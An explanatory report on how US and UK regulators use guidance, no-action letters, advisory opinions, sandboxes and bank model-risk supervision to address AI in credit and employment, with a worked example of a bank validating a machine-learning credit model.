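# Regulatory guidance, no-action letters and technical assistance for emerging AI risks

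## The instruments agencies use before they write rules

Regulatory agencies apply and enforce the statutes that legislatures pass. When a new technology brings risks that no existing rule mentions, an agency can write a new binding rule or sue a firm under existing law. It can also take a milder step, such as publishing its reading of the law, writing to a single company, or letting firms try out a product while its staff watch. Lawyers call an agency's official statements of what it expects or intends *soft law* if they do not themselves create legal duties. Agencies have issued a good deal of soft law on artificial intelligence. The European Union passed a binding AI Act in 2024, while regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have mostly applied older laws on credit, employment and consumer protection, and have used soft law to explain how those laws apply to AI.

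Suppose a lender wants to replace its credit scorecard with a machine-learning model, a program that finds its own patterns in past loans and may weigh several hundred facts about each applicant. In the US, its lawyers will first consult the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) page *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the rule covers everything from standards of creditworthiness to the notices that lenders send. It has no provision on machine learning. But in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), the department, the CFPB and several other agencies said that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. The lender still does not know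 what the law requires of its model.

A lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. When a decision depends on three hundred interacting variables, it is not obvious which reasons are the main ones.

The other difficulty is disparate impact, the unequal effect of a neutral practice on a protected group. A model can have this effect without ever seeing an applicant's race. If it marks down people who attended certain colleges, and most students at those colleges are Black, it can turn away Black applicants more often without anyone intending it. In employment, the Civil Rights Act lets workers sue over such effects unless the employer can show a business need for the practice. In credit, the CFPB struck the "effects test" from Regulation B in April 2026 and declared that the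 credit statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The National Consumer Law Center criticised the change in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the center is helping to represent two groups that sued over the change in October. A cautious lender will keep testing its model, since a court may restore the effects test.

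### What each instrument would give the lender

The agency could publish a **guidance document**, a general statement that interprets the law or describes how the agency will use its discretion. ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, uses the classic definitions from a Justice Department manual, which separate interpretive rules (how the agency reads a statute or regulation) from policy statements (how it proposes to use a power it has). An interpretive rule might explain that our lender's notices must name the variable that hurt the applicant most, however odd that variable looks. A policy statement might announce that the agency will look first at lenders that never test their models for gaps between groups. Neither is supposed to create a new duty, though courts have sometimes found that such documents bind in practice. The lender need not ask for guidance, and its competitors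 get the same text. The Social Security Administration's *Explanation of agency guidance documents* defines guidance as general, so a statement about one party does not count.

**Technical assistance** is explanatory material or direct help on how existing law applies, which the agency says makes no new policy. For the lender, it might be a question-and-answer page explaining that Regulation B covers a model built by a vendor and that the lender remains responsible. The disclaimer matters because an agency that claims only to restate the law has less to justify. The page explains the law to a firm that follows it, but the agency makes the firm no promise.

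If the lender wants an answer about its own model, it can ask for an **advisory opinion**, a written answer on how the law applies to a stated set of facts. It would describe the model's variables and how it picks reasons for the notice, and ask whether that satisfies Regulation B. The value of the answer depends heavily on the statute. The credit discrimination act protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official CFPB interpretation, even if the bureau later withdraws it, but not for loans made after the withdrawal. In June 2026, the bureau rescinded an opinion that lenders had used to design credit programs for disadvantaged groups, according to *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* (Lee, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reported that the bureau considered the opinion "now outdated" after its own change to Regulation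 B.

A **no-action letter** is narrower. In it, the agency, or sometimes only its staff, tells one firm that it does not intend to act against a described product. The letter does not declare the product lawful or stop a rejected applicant or a state attorney general from suing. The CFPB gave such a letter in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender that used education and work history in its model. Under the no-action letter policy the CFPB (2025) issued, a letter would lapse automatically once the product no longer fitted the description, unless the firm obtained an amended one. A lender that retrains its model every few months could therefore lose its protection or need repeated amendments.

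The last instrument is the **regulatory sandbox**, a scheme in which selected firms test a product under an agency's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. The lender might run its model on a limited number of real applications for a year, report the results by group, and promise to compensate anyone it harms. What it gets in return varies widely. National Mortgage News' *CFPB issues new fintech sandbox and no-action letter policy* described a version in which an approved firm could receive a safe harbour (protection from liability if it meets stated conditions) under three named credit and payment statutes, which is much more than a no-action letter offers. Elsewhere a sandbox may offer little beyond data, computing power and a regulator's advice.

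| Instrument | Who starts it | Whom it addresses | Published? | What protection the firm gets | How easily the agency undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance document | The agency, often after repeated questions from firms | Everyone under the law concerned | Yes, as a rule | Usually none; some credit statutes protect good-faith reliance on an official interpretation | Quickly, usually without public comment |
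| Technical assistance | The agency, or a firm that asks for help | Usually a whole group, such as employers | General material, yes; individual help, often not | None | Very easily; it can take down the page |
| Advisory opinion | Usually a firm or trade group that asks | The asker, and in practice others with the same facts | Usually | From persuasive value to a full legal defence, depending on the statute | Easily, though past reliance may stay safe |
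| No-action letter | A firm that applies | One firm and one described product | Usually, without trade secrets | The agency or its staff does not intend to act; others may still sue | Easily; it may also lapse when the product changes |
| Regulatory sandbox | The agency opens the scheme, then firms apply | The firms it selects, for a set period | The scheme, yes; details of each test vary | From advice alone to a safe harbour | It ends on its date, or the agency closes it |
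| Binding rule, for comparison | The agency, often because Congress told it to | Everyone the rule covers | Always | Firms know what the law requires on that point | Only through a new rule, a court or Congress |

### How a binding rule is made

Agencies make binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and names the legal authority for it. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency then reviews the comments, revises the proposal if it sees reason to, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its purpose and its answers to the comments. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later for a major rule, roughly one with a yearly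 economic effect of $100 million or more.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews significant rules, both as proposals and in final form, and the costliest need an analysis showing that benefits justify costs. After publication, opponents can ask a court to throw a rule out as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. An agency can skip the proposal stage for good cause, such as a natural disaster, but a new kind of credit model would be unlikely to qualify. Agencies seldom skip this stage for major rules. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, they issued between two and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal outside the pandemic years.

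Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary. The figure of about four years comes from the GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), which followed 16 rules and found a range from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small, the GAO cautioned that it did not represent all agencies, and the longest rule raised the average. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* examined 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days, with 46 percent done in under a year. It counted from when a rule first appeared on the government's public agenda, so it missed any earlier work. The paper also set out to argue that agencies face too few obstacles. It is still the better evidence on the typical major rule, though 40 of the 361 took more than five years.

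The CFPB has made rules both very quickly and very slowly. It proposed its change to disparate impact in November 2025 and finalized it in April 2026, after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In 2010, Congress told the bureau to have lenders collect data on small-business loans, but the latest version of that rule does not require compliance until January 2028. The legal steps were much the same. The difference came mostly from how badly the people in charge wanted the result, along with the difficulty of the subject and the fights over it.

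### Why agencies start with less

If an agency can finish a rule in five months when it wants to, it must have reasons besides speed for starting with softer instruments. One is that it may not yet know which tests work on a machine-learning model. It could then write the wrong test into a rule, and repealing the rule would mean going through the same procedure again. Letters and sandboxes also give the agency information, because the applicant has to describe what it is building.

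Agencies also issue guidance because regulated firms ask for it. Parrillo's *Challenges Agencies Face in Communicating by Guidance* draws on interviews with 135 people in agencies, industries and advocacy groups. Typically, a company employee asks an official whether some course of action is acceptable. Soon different officials are giving different answers, and firms with good contacts get better ones. Senior managers then settle on one answer and post it for everyone, which leaves the agency with a guidance document it hadn't planned to write. Our lender's question about its notices could easily start this process.

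The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) argues that agencies often use guidance to impose new requirements while avoiding public comment. It reports that the number of federal guidance materials rose from more than 73,000 to almost 110,000 between fall 2020 and summer 2022. That count doesn't settle the argument, because it doesn't distinguish informational leaflets from documents that in effect impose requirements. But even a document that began as a helpful answer can put pressure on every firm that reads it, and the agency will have heard from fewer people than it would have in a rulemaking.

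Agencies can also withdraw these instruments easily. The CFPB adopted a no-action letter policy in 2016, loosened it in 2019, scrapped it in 2022 and introduced a stricter one in January 2025, days before a change of president. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) attributes these changes to broad discretion combined with turnover in leadership. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) immediately noted that the incoming leaders could drop the new policy just as quickly. A firm that spends two years building a product around such a policy risks losing its protection after the next election.

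### The regulators and their powers

Which of these instruments matter to a firm depends largely on whether the agency behind them can examine the firm routinely. Some agencies can do so without having to suspect a violation, while others can only investigate and sue.

Three agencies supervise and examine banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, the Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees most of the remaining state banks. Their examiners visit every 12 to 18 months, but are at the largest banks more or less permanently. The agencies also issue *supervisory guidance* on sound practice, which examiners keep in mind during inspections.

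The CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and some non-bank lenders, such as mortgage and payday lenders. It also writes rules and files lawsuits. Its capacity is in doubt because the administration tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its staff, though a federal appeals court blocked the attempt in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*).

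The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines the brokers and investment advisers that register with it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which covers derivatives, examines exchanges and clearing houses but leaves much of the front-line inspection of trading firms to an industry body, the National Futures Association.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no examiners of this kind. It polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy outside banking by demanding documents and bringing cases. It can write rules against such practices, but it usually has to follow a more laborious procedure than ordinary notice and comment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against job discrimination, and usually starts investigating when a worker files a charge. Under Title VII, the main employment section of the Civil Rights Act,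 it can issue guidance on what counts as discrimination but not binding rules, so that guidance is not an interim step toward a rule.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses financial firms, writes rules for them, supervises them and fines them. *AI regulation in the UK*, an early 2026 survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the FCA has ruled out special AI rules, prefers testing schemes and has taken no enforcement action over AI.

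The lender's contact with regulators over its new model therefore depends largely on its legal form. If it is a large national bank, an OCC examiner will ask for the model's documentation whether or not anyone has complained, and can ask questions based on guidance documents. If it is an online company without a bank charter, it may never meet a federal examiner, and may first learn a regulator's view of its model when it receives a demand for documents.

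## How guidance without legal force changes what firms do

If the federal regulators of consumer lending jointly advised lenders to test their credit models every quarter for gaps between groups, a lender that tested once a year would break no law, because no statute mentions quarterly tests. A national bank would probably start testing every quarter anyway, while an online lender might never read the document. The law on guidance explains very little of that difference, because it mostly governs what an agency can publish without first asking for public comment.

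### What an agency can publish without public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from its notice-and-comment requirements, so the regulators in our example could publish their advice the day they finished writing it. But a policy statement must leave the agency free to decide each case on its facts, so the lender that tests once a year must get a real chance to argue that annual testing is enough for its model.

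It is less clear whether the same condition applies to interpretive rules. The Yale law professor Parrillo (2018) told a House committee that judges and officials are inconsistent about it. More of the cases let an agency apply an interpretive rule as rigidly as a regulation, provided that it reached the content by actually interpreting a statute or regulation. That requirement would be a problem for our regulators, because nobody can get from a ban on discrimination to "every quarter" by interpretation alone. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a federal appeals court threw out an eight-foot minimum for fences around dangerous animals for much the same reason. The regulation required only sound enclosures, and the department had picked the number in an internal memo.

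The leading case on guidance that works as a binding rule is *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). The Environmental Protection Agency had issued guidance telling state authorities when to require more pollution monitoring in factories' operating permits. The document ended with a statement that it was only guidance and created no rights, but the federal appeals court in Washington disregarded this. The court considered whether the agency treated the document as binding in its field operations, based enforcement on it, and led companies and states to believe that permits would be invalid unless they followed it. It concluded that the guidance was binding in practice and set it aside because the agency had skipped public comment.

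Judges mostly apply this test by reading the document for words like "shall" where "may" would do, and agency lawyers have learned to avoid such words. The test therefore invalidates much less guidance than its wording suggests. Parrillo could find only one appellate decision that clearly struck guidance down purely because officials applied it rigidly, a 2015 immigration ruling from a divided court.

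A firm that wants to challenge guidance in court must also show that it is final agency action, the only kind judges review. Under the usual definition, from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and its action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Guidance often meets the first condition and fails the second. A careful disclaimer therefore makes the document look less like a rule and also makes it harder to challenge. Courts still hear some challenges. In *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), an appeals court allowed Texas to challenge the employment commission's guidance on criminal records in hiring, because the document bound the commission's own staff and set out which policies were safe for employers. The court then held that the commission had no power to issue the guidance.

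### What guidance is worth in a lawsuit

Suppose instead that the lender ignores the guidance and a rejected applicant sues. The judge has to decide what the credit statute means, and can consider the agency's document in doing so. The *Chevron* doctrine used to require judges, in many cases, to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading of the statute themselves.

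*Loper Bright* changed less for guidance than for regulations, because most guidance already fell under an older and weaker standard from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which survives. Under *Skidmore*, judges respect an agency's view to the extent that it persuades them, considering how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Under *Loper Bright*, a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and kept to it. That ought to help the groups suing over the CFPB's April 2026 change to Regulation B, since the bureau abandoned a reading that regulators had held for decades.

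The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers who represent borrowers to take the reasoning in CFPB guidance and argue it as their own, even where the bureau has withdrawn the document, because a judge looking for the best reading of the law cares little who made the argument. The NCLC is an advocacy group that wants the old guidance to keep its influence, and a judge could equally treat a withdrawal as a sign of doubt. But the bureau's withdrawal notice did not criticise any particular interpretation, so it gives a judge little reason to doubt one.

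### Why firms comply anyway

The best evidence suggests that firms follow guidance for reasons other than its legal weight, so *Loper Bright* may not have made them bolder. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo reports that of the dozens of people who explained to him why firms follow guidance, only four mentioned the respect judges give it. Firms were thinking about their next inspection or application.

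The article developed from a 2017 report to ACUS and uses the same 135 interviews as his account of how guidance comes about. He conducted them between September 2016 and July 2017, without a fixed questionnaire, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. He started with well-connected people at ACUS and asked each interviewee to suggest others. About a quarter of the interviewees worked in agencies, nearly half in industry, and a fifth in advocacy groups and unions. The interviews covered eight fields, including drugs, pollution, aviation and banking.

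Parrillo found that the pressure on firms came mainly from four sources, and that it was weak where these were missing.

| Firm | Does it need the agency's approval? | How often does it meet the agency? | Does it have compliance staff? | What does enforcement threaten? | Reported pull of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug maker seeking approval | Yes, before it can sell anything | Constantly | Yes, with a whole department for dealing with the agency | Loss of time and of costly trials | Very strong |
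| Large bank | Yes, for mergers and new branches | At least yearly, counting all its regulators | Yes | Lower ratings, limits on growth, dropped products | Strong |
| Non-bank lender under the CFPB | Not from a federal regulator | Rarely, unless it is large | If it can afford them | A lawsuit, if the bureau finds it | Weaker |
| Advertiser or retailer under the FTC | No | Only in an investigation | Varies | A slow case that the agency must prove from scratch | Weak |
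| Ordinary employer under the workplace safety agency | No | About once a century | Rarely, below 500 to 1,000 workers | Usually a fine of a few thousand dollars | Weak |

The approval effect is easiest to see with drugs. A company that wants to run its trials differently from the guidance may hear from officials that "you can, but it will be a review issue". It would then have to pay for the trials before finding out whether they count, and few companies take that risk. No US agency approves credit models in this way, but a bank needs permission to merge or open a branch, and unresolved complaints from examiners can delay that permission. One interviewee described a bank that disagreed with the CFPB and then learned from the OCC that it could not grow until it settled.

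Most of the pressure on banks to follow guidance comes from their need to stay on good terms with their examiners. Banking law is so complicated that every bank breaks some of it, so each wants examiners who will assume it made an honest mistake. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was "just guidance". Another interviewee recalled an examiner who faulted a bank by citing his own article in a Federal Reserve magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank gave way. The bank agencies have since promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, but banks still have the same reason to please their examiners.

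A bank will resist guidance if enough money is at stake. One interviewee, who had worked in consumer finance, thought a bank would not quarrel with a regulator over a business line worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million. She added that many schemes to serve poorer customers are in the smaller category, so cautious guidance can end them. A lender's experiment with a model that approves more applicants without credit histories could easily be one of these.

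The people in a firm who read guidance are often compliance officers. Many are not lawyers and don't much care whether an instruction comes from a regulation or a bulletin, since their job is to find out what the agency wants and put it into company policy. Product managers also have reason to be careful, because a bank may drop a product when a regulator opens a case over it, which damages the careers of those who built it.

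Reputation matters more in consumer finance than in some other fields. Studies of share prices find that when a company is accused of harming its own customers or investors, its value often falls by much more than the expected penalties, about seven times as much in accounting fraud cases. When a company has harmed outsiders, as with most pollution, its value falls by roughly the amount of the penalties. A discriminatory credit model harms applicants, and a former CFPB official told Parrillo that a public accusation of racial discrimination would make lenders change their practices where a lesser accusation might not. Small private lenders, however, have no share price and often no brand to protect.

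Guidance appears to have less effect when it comes from the FTC. David Vladeck, who ran its consumer protection bureau, said that the agency sued about 25 fraudulent debt-settlement firms one by one, and that the rest carried on until it issued a binding rule. He also doubted that guidance could raise standards among reputable companies, with the partial exception of the 2009 advice on product endorsements, which he thought restored a norm that social media had disturbed. This is one former official's opinion, but a former CFPB official separately said that mortgage companies paid more attention to the CFPB's guidance than to the FTC's. These accounts are discouraging for the use of guidance on AI products outside banking, where the FTC is the main federal consumer regulator.

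Parrillo recorded what people said about compliance but did not measure it. His referral method favoured insiders. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 had once worked in one, and those who now advise firms on guidance have some incentive to believe that it matters. Banking specialists made up at most 11 percent of all interviewees, or about fifteen people. The interviews also took place before regulators had said much about AI. Still, people on opposite sides, such as drug company lawyers and the campaigners at Public Citizen who monitor the drug agency, gave similar accounts of where the pressure to follow guidance is strong, and their explanation does not depend on the technology.

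### Financial regulators in other countries

Evidence from abroad supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker than it first looks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that regulate general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) without having a leading developer of their own. The sample includes Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and the EU, but not the United States or China. From official texts published by 30 July 2026, the researchers extracted 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses and reporting serious incidents.

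They then coded each provision by its wording and by who issued it. "Must" counts as a requirement. "Should" counts as *enforceable soft law* if the body that wrote it has enforcement powers, and as non-enforceable if it does not. Of 181 recommendations, 55 counted as enforceable. Fifteen of those 55 came from financial services, which had only 21 provisions in the whole dataset. The 21 came from five documents, all soft law, issued in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India. None of the 15 came from India's document, because an advisory committee wrote it rather than the supervisor.

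Schwab and her co-authors explain the result much as Parrillo would. A financial regulator writes to firms already on its register, and a firm that disregards the letter can expect to be asked about it at the next meeting. That is plausible, but the figure of 15 out of 21 cannot confirm it, because financial regulators nearly always have enforcement powers and so almost any "should" they write counts as enforceable under this coding. Korea's guidelines ask financial companies to report serious AI incidents immediately, but they are voluntary and carry no penalty for failing to report. Under a second code, for what backs each recommendation, only 32 of the 181 had an enforcement route, which suggests that the label "enforceable" was applied too broadly. The study did not observe whether firms complied. Its one report of changed behaviour comes from a Chilean expert, who said that chatbots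 on the country's shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it.

Among the single-sector rules in the mapping, every enforceable provision applied to a system already running inside a supervised organisation, and the four provisions that concerned the underlying model were all non-enforceable. A bank may feel obliged to test the model it uses, while the company that built the model feels no such obligation.

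Contracts can extend this pressure to vendors. A bank that has to explain a purchased model to its examiner needs documents from the vendor, and a sensible bank will require them in the purchase agreement, sometimes by copying the guidance word for word. The bank can then sue the vendor for failing to deliver documents that the vendor never owed the regulator. Parrillo found related arrangements. Doctors' practices too small to employ compliance staff hire billing companies that follow government guidance for them, and the environmental agency often makes following its guidance a condition of settling a case. Neither study measured how often AI vendors accept such terms, and a small lender buying from a very large software company may have little power to negotiate them.

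### When following guidance is a legal defence

Firms follow guidance to avoid trouble with an agency, but in some statutes Congress has also given them legal protection for doing so. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that conformed in good faith to an official CFPB rule or interpretation, or to an approval from an employee whom the bureau has authorised to give one. Unlike a no-action letter, the Act also protects the lender against lawsuits by private plaintiffs.

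The reliance defence covers Regulation B and the official commentary printed with it. Both went through public comment, as NCLC points out, so the bureau cannot quietly remove them. The defence also covers an advisory opinion if the bureau issues it as an official interpretation. The bureau issued its circulars as policy statements for other enforcers, with a notice that they gave nobody any rights. A lender therefore could not have used a 2022 circular on adverse action notices and complex algorithms as a defence. It would hardly have needed to, because the bureau was telling lenders to do more, and a reliance defence only matters when an official document permits something.

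The rule for employers is stricter. Under section 713(b) of Title VII, an employer must prove that it acted in good faith, in conformity with and in reliance on a "written interpretation or opinion" of the EEOC. A document that the employer discovers after a worker has sued does not qualify, because the employer cannot have relied on it. The commission's procedural regulations also limit which documents count, mainly to opinion letters that the commission itself has approved and texts that it has published in the *Federal Register* and designated for this purpose.

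Technical assistance usually gives no protection because staff can post it without a vote of the commissioners, so it lacks the formal approval that the regulations require. An employer that closely follows a page on hiring software may look more responsible to a judge and may be less likely to break the law, but it still has to defend its hiring tool on the merits. Neither statute's defence protects a firm from claims under a state's own discrimination law.

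Title VII's defence, like the one for lenders, covers only decisions made before the guidance is withdrawn. In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had allowed employers to take race and sex into account in some voluntary plans. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can still invoke the guidelines for decisions made before the rescission but not for later ones. The Supreme Court decisions that permit some of these plans remain in force, so an employer with an existing plan now has to rely on those cases instead of the commission's approval. An employer that adjusted a hiring algorithm because of official advice would be in the same position if the advice were withdrawn.

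### The objection about public comment

These pressures strengthen the complaint that guidance lets agencies avoid public comment. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes this complaint, as does the Pacific Legal Foundation. If firms feel compelled to test every quarter, the guidance is in effect a new regulation. A small lender could have told the agency during a comment period that quarterly tests on a few hundred loans produce mostly noise, but the agency did not have to hold one. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *How agencies make law without making law* calls for Congress to strike down such documents under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel agency rules by simple majority. Congress used the act in 2018 to cancel a CFPB bulletin on discrimination in car loans arranged through dealers, five years after the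 bureau issued it.

Parrillo's interviews support the critics' main factual claim, that many firms have no practical choice but to follow guidance. They give less support to the claim that officials intend this. Congress creates the permit requirements, inspections and heavy penalties that would make firms attentive to anything an agency wrote. He argues that if agencies were barred from issuing guidance they expected firms to follow, many and perhaps most could issue none.

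Defenders of guidance usually reply that firms want to know what the agency thinks. A former senior drug official said that companies ought to be glad to learn of an objection before they spend $100 million on a study. Without the published advice on quarterly tests, an examiner who favored them would still do so, and the bank would find out during the inspection. This answers critics who want less guidance, but not those who want the agency to seek comments before it publishes, because an agency can do this with a draft without a full rulemaking, as the drug agency often does.

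Agencies often refuse to make exceptions to their guidance, though Parrillo found that they seldom do so in bad faith. When an agency grants one, competitors complain and other firms ask for the same treatment, and each request takes up senior staff time. He recommends that agencies give written public reasons for each exception and apply them to everyone in a similar position. He admits that this takes resources, and an agency short of staff will find it easier to refuse.

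Public comment also matters when guidance relaxes a demand. If the regulators announced that testing once every three years was enough, lenders would adopt that schedule at once, without pressure. An applicant harmed by an untested model could in theory ask the agency to be stricter in a particular case, but applicants and the groups that represent them are almost never present when an agency deals with a single firm. Parrillo therefore suggests that agencies seek their views while drafting the guidance.

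## Supervisory guidance on models used by banks

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on model risk management, a bank's procedures for listing, testing, challenging and monitoring the models it relies on. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and for fifteen years American examiners used it to review models of all kinds, from mortgage scorecards to fraud detectors. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is shorter and milder, and it does not cover generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

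### How the 2011 guidance reached a model

SR 11-7 depended on what the agencies called effective challenge, meaning that people who understand a model and have no stake in its success should be able to criticise it and get it changed. The agencies expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models and to validate them by checking that each design made sense and that its predictions held up against later outcomes. They also expected a review of every model at least once a year, though no statute mentions any of these practices.

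The guidance mattered because examiners checked banks against it. An examination team typically asks for the bank's model inventory, picks out some important models and reads their validation reports. An examiner does not need to know any machine learning to spot a model that is missing from the inventory or has not been independently tested. If the gap looks serious, the examiner writes it up as a *matter requiring attention* (MRA), a confidential finding that the bank's managers and board must resolve. The American Action Forum (2026), a centre-right think tank, observes that MRAs are informal but often work as de facto mandates.

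The confidentiality of supervisory information causes further difficulty when a bank has bought its model from an outside supplier. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government to let banks share this information with suppliers where this is needed to answer an examiner. Without that permission, a bank may have to ask its supplier to fix a problem without showing it the examiner's description.

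A bank's risk department has to answer the examiner's questions, so it asks the developers the same questions first. Developers who expect this will prefer methods for which answers are readily available.

### One credit model on its way through a bank

Suppose the lender from the earlier sections is a national bank with $80 billion in assets, and it wants a machine-learning model for credit card applications while SR 11-7 is still in force. Its existing scorecard adds up points for fifteen facts about the applicant. The developers' first version of the new model combines thousands of small decision trees, uses three hundred variables and retrains itself every week on new repayment data.

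The first changes come during development, when the developers must explain in writing what the model is for, where its data came from and why they chose this method over others. They also need evidence for each variable, and justifying all three hundred is a lot of work. They drop the number of times an applicant has changed phone company because nobody can explain why it should predict default. They end up with sixty variables and a slightly less accurate model. They also add a constraint so that, other things being equal, an extra missed payment can never raise a score. The constraint has little downside, and it saves them from having to explain such a result later.

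The model then goes to a validation team that did not build it. The team tests it on applicants from a later period than the training data and compares it with a simpler model. Suppose they find that one strong variable, the number of calls from the collections department, exists only for customers who have already missed a payment. The variable in effect contains the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The developers remove it, and in this case the procedure has prevented a loss.

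The validators also object to the weekly retraining, because every Monday the bank would be using a model that nobody had validated. The bank therefore freezes the model and retrains it once a year. This is probably the largest design change, and no one at the agencies asked for it. The bank could have built automatic tests for each weekly version and defended them to its examiner, but the gain from fresher data was small, and an examiner who had never seen such a system might have written a finding.

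A committee approves the model for credit lines under $10,000, with the old scorecard running alongside for comparison. Defaults take a year or more to show up, so in the meantime the monitoring staff check every month whether new applicants still resemble those in the training data. If they don't, the bank adjusts the model, and if the adjustment is large enough, the validators review the model again.

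It is hard to say how much of this is due to SR 11-7. Lenders must give reasons to the applicants they refuse, which also favours fewer variables and simpler relationships, and a sensible bank would look for the collections error anyway.

### What the industry said about the effect

Banks and their advisers have mostly said that the guidance, or uncertainty about it, slowed their use of newer methods. In its 2025 comment, the Consumer Bankers Association asked the government to encourage adoption of AI by clarifying how model guidance applies to it. The association also wanted the agencies to educate their staff, to "alleviate ungrounded concerns about AI use". If that complaint is fair, examiners' unfamiliarity with the methods was part of the obstacle, and a new guidance document would not fix that.

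Bankers had voiced a related worry in 2021, when the agencies asked them for information about machine learning. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reported that some feared the request would lead to rules that hindered promising methods in credit decisions and stress testing. By their own account, then, even a request for information can make banks hesitate.

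These statements come from people who wanted lighter supervision, and the trade group's comment requested it. They do not separate the effect of SR 11-7 from that of credit law or ordinary caution about new software. The April 2026 change allows a better test. Researchers could compare the models adopted by otherwise similar banks just above and just below the new $30 billion line, though they would need several years of data and access to banks' private inventories.

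### The promise not to enforce guidance

The agencies had already tried to weaken the link between guidance and criticism. In 2018 they issued a joint statement on the role of supervisory guidance, which they turned into regulations in 2021 after bank trade groups petitioned them to make it binding. Under these rules, guidance does not have the force of law, and the agencies may not bring an enforcement action for a breach of it. Examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, but they may still cite it as an example of sound practice.

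An examiner could no longer write that a bank had violated SR 11-7, but could still write that leaving a large credit model untested was an unsafe practice, and mention SR 11-7 to show what prudent banks do. The bank would have had to fix the same problem either way.

Some evidence suggests that old habits persisted after the rule. SR 11-7 called for a yearly review of each model to check whether it still worked and whether the bank had tested it enough. Some people took this to mean a full validation every year. In 2025, four years after the rule, the OCC was still correcting this misreading for community banks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the agency also told examiners not to criticise a bank solely for how often it validates its models, if its approach suits its risks. The correction suggests that the belief was common enough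 to need a bulletin, though it does not show how many examiners had insisted on annual validation.

### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, though the FDIC largely spared those under $1 billion | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
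| The risk in view | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| How often to look again | At least yearly | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Who should validate | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Experts independent enough to be objective; the quality of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
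| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside its scope |

Few of the country's more than four thousand banks have over $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it depends heavily on complex models or does business unusual for a community bank. For other smaller banks, the agencies assume that internal procedures suited to the bank's size are enough.

For a large bank, the central concept is now *materiality*, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. Complexity is part of a separate concept, inherent risk, so a very complicated model that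 chooses who receives a marketing email can be immaterial. The bank may only list that model and watch in case its role grows. The card model, which supports billions of dollars of lending, would get full scrutiny.

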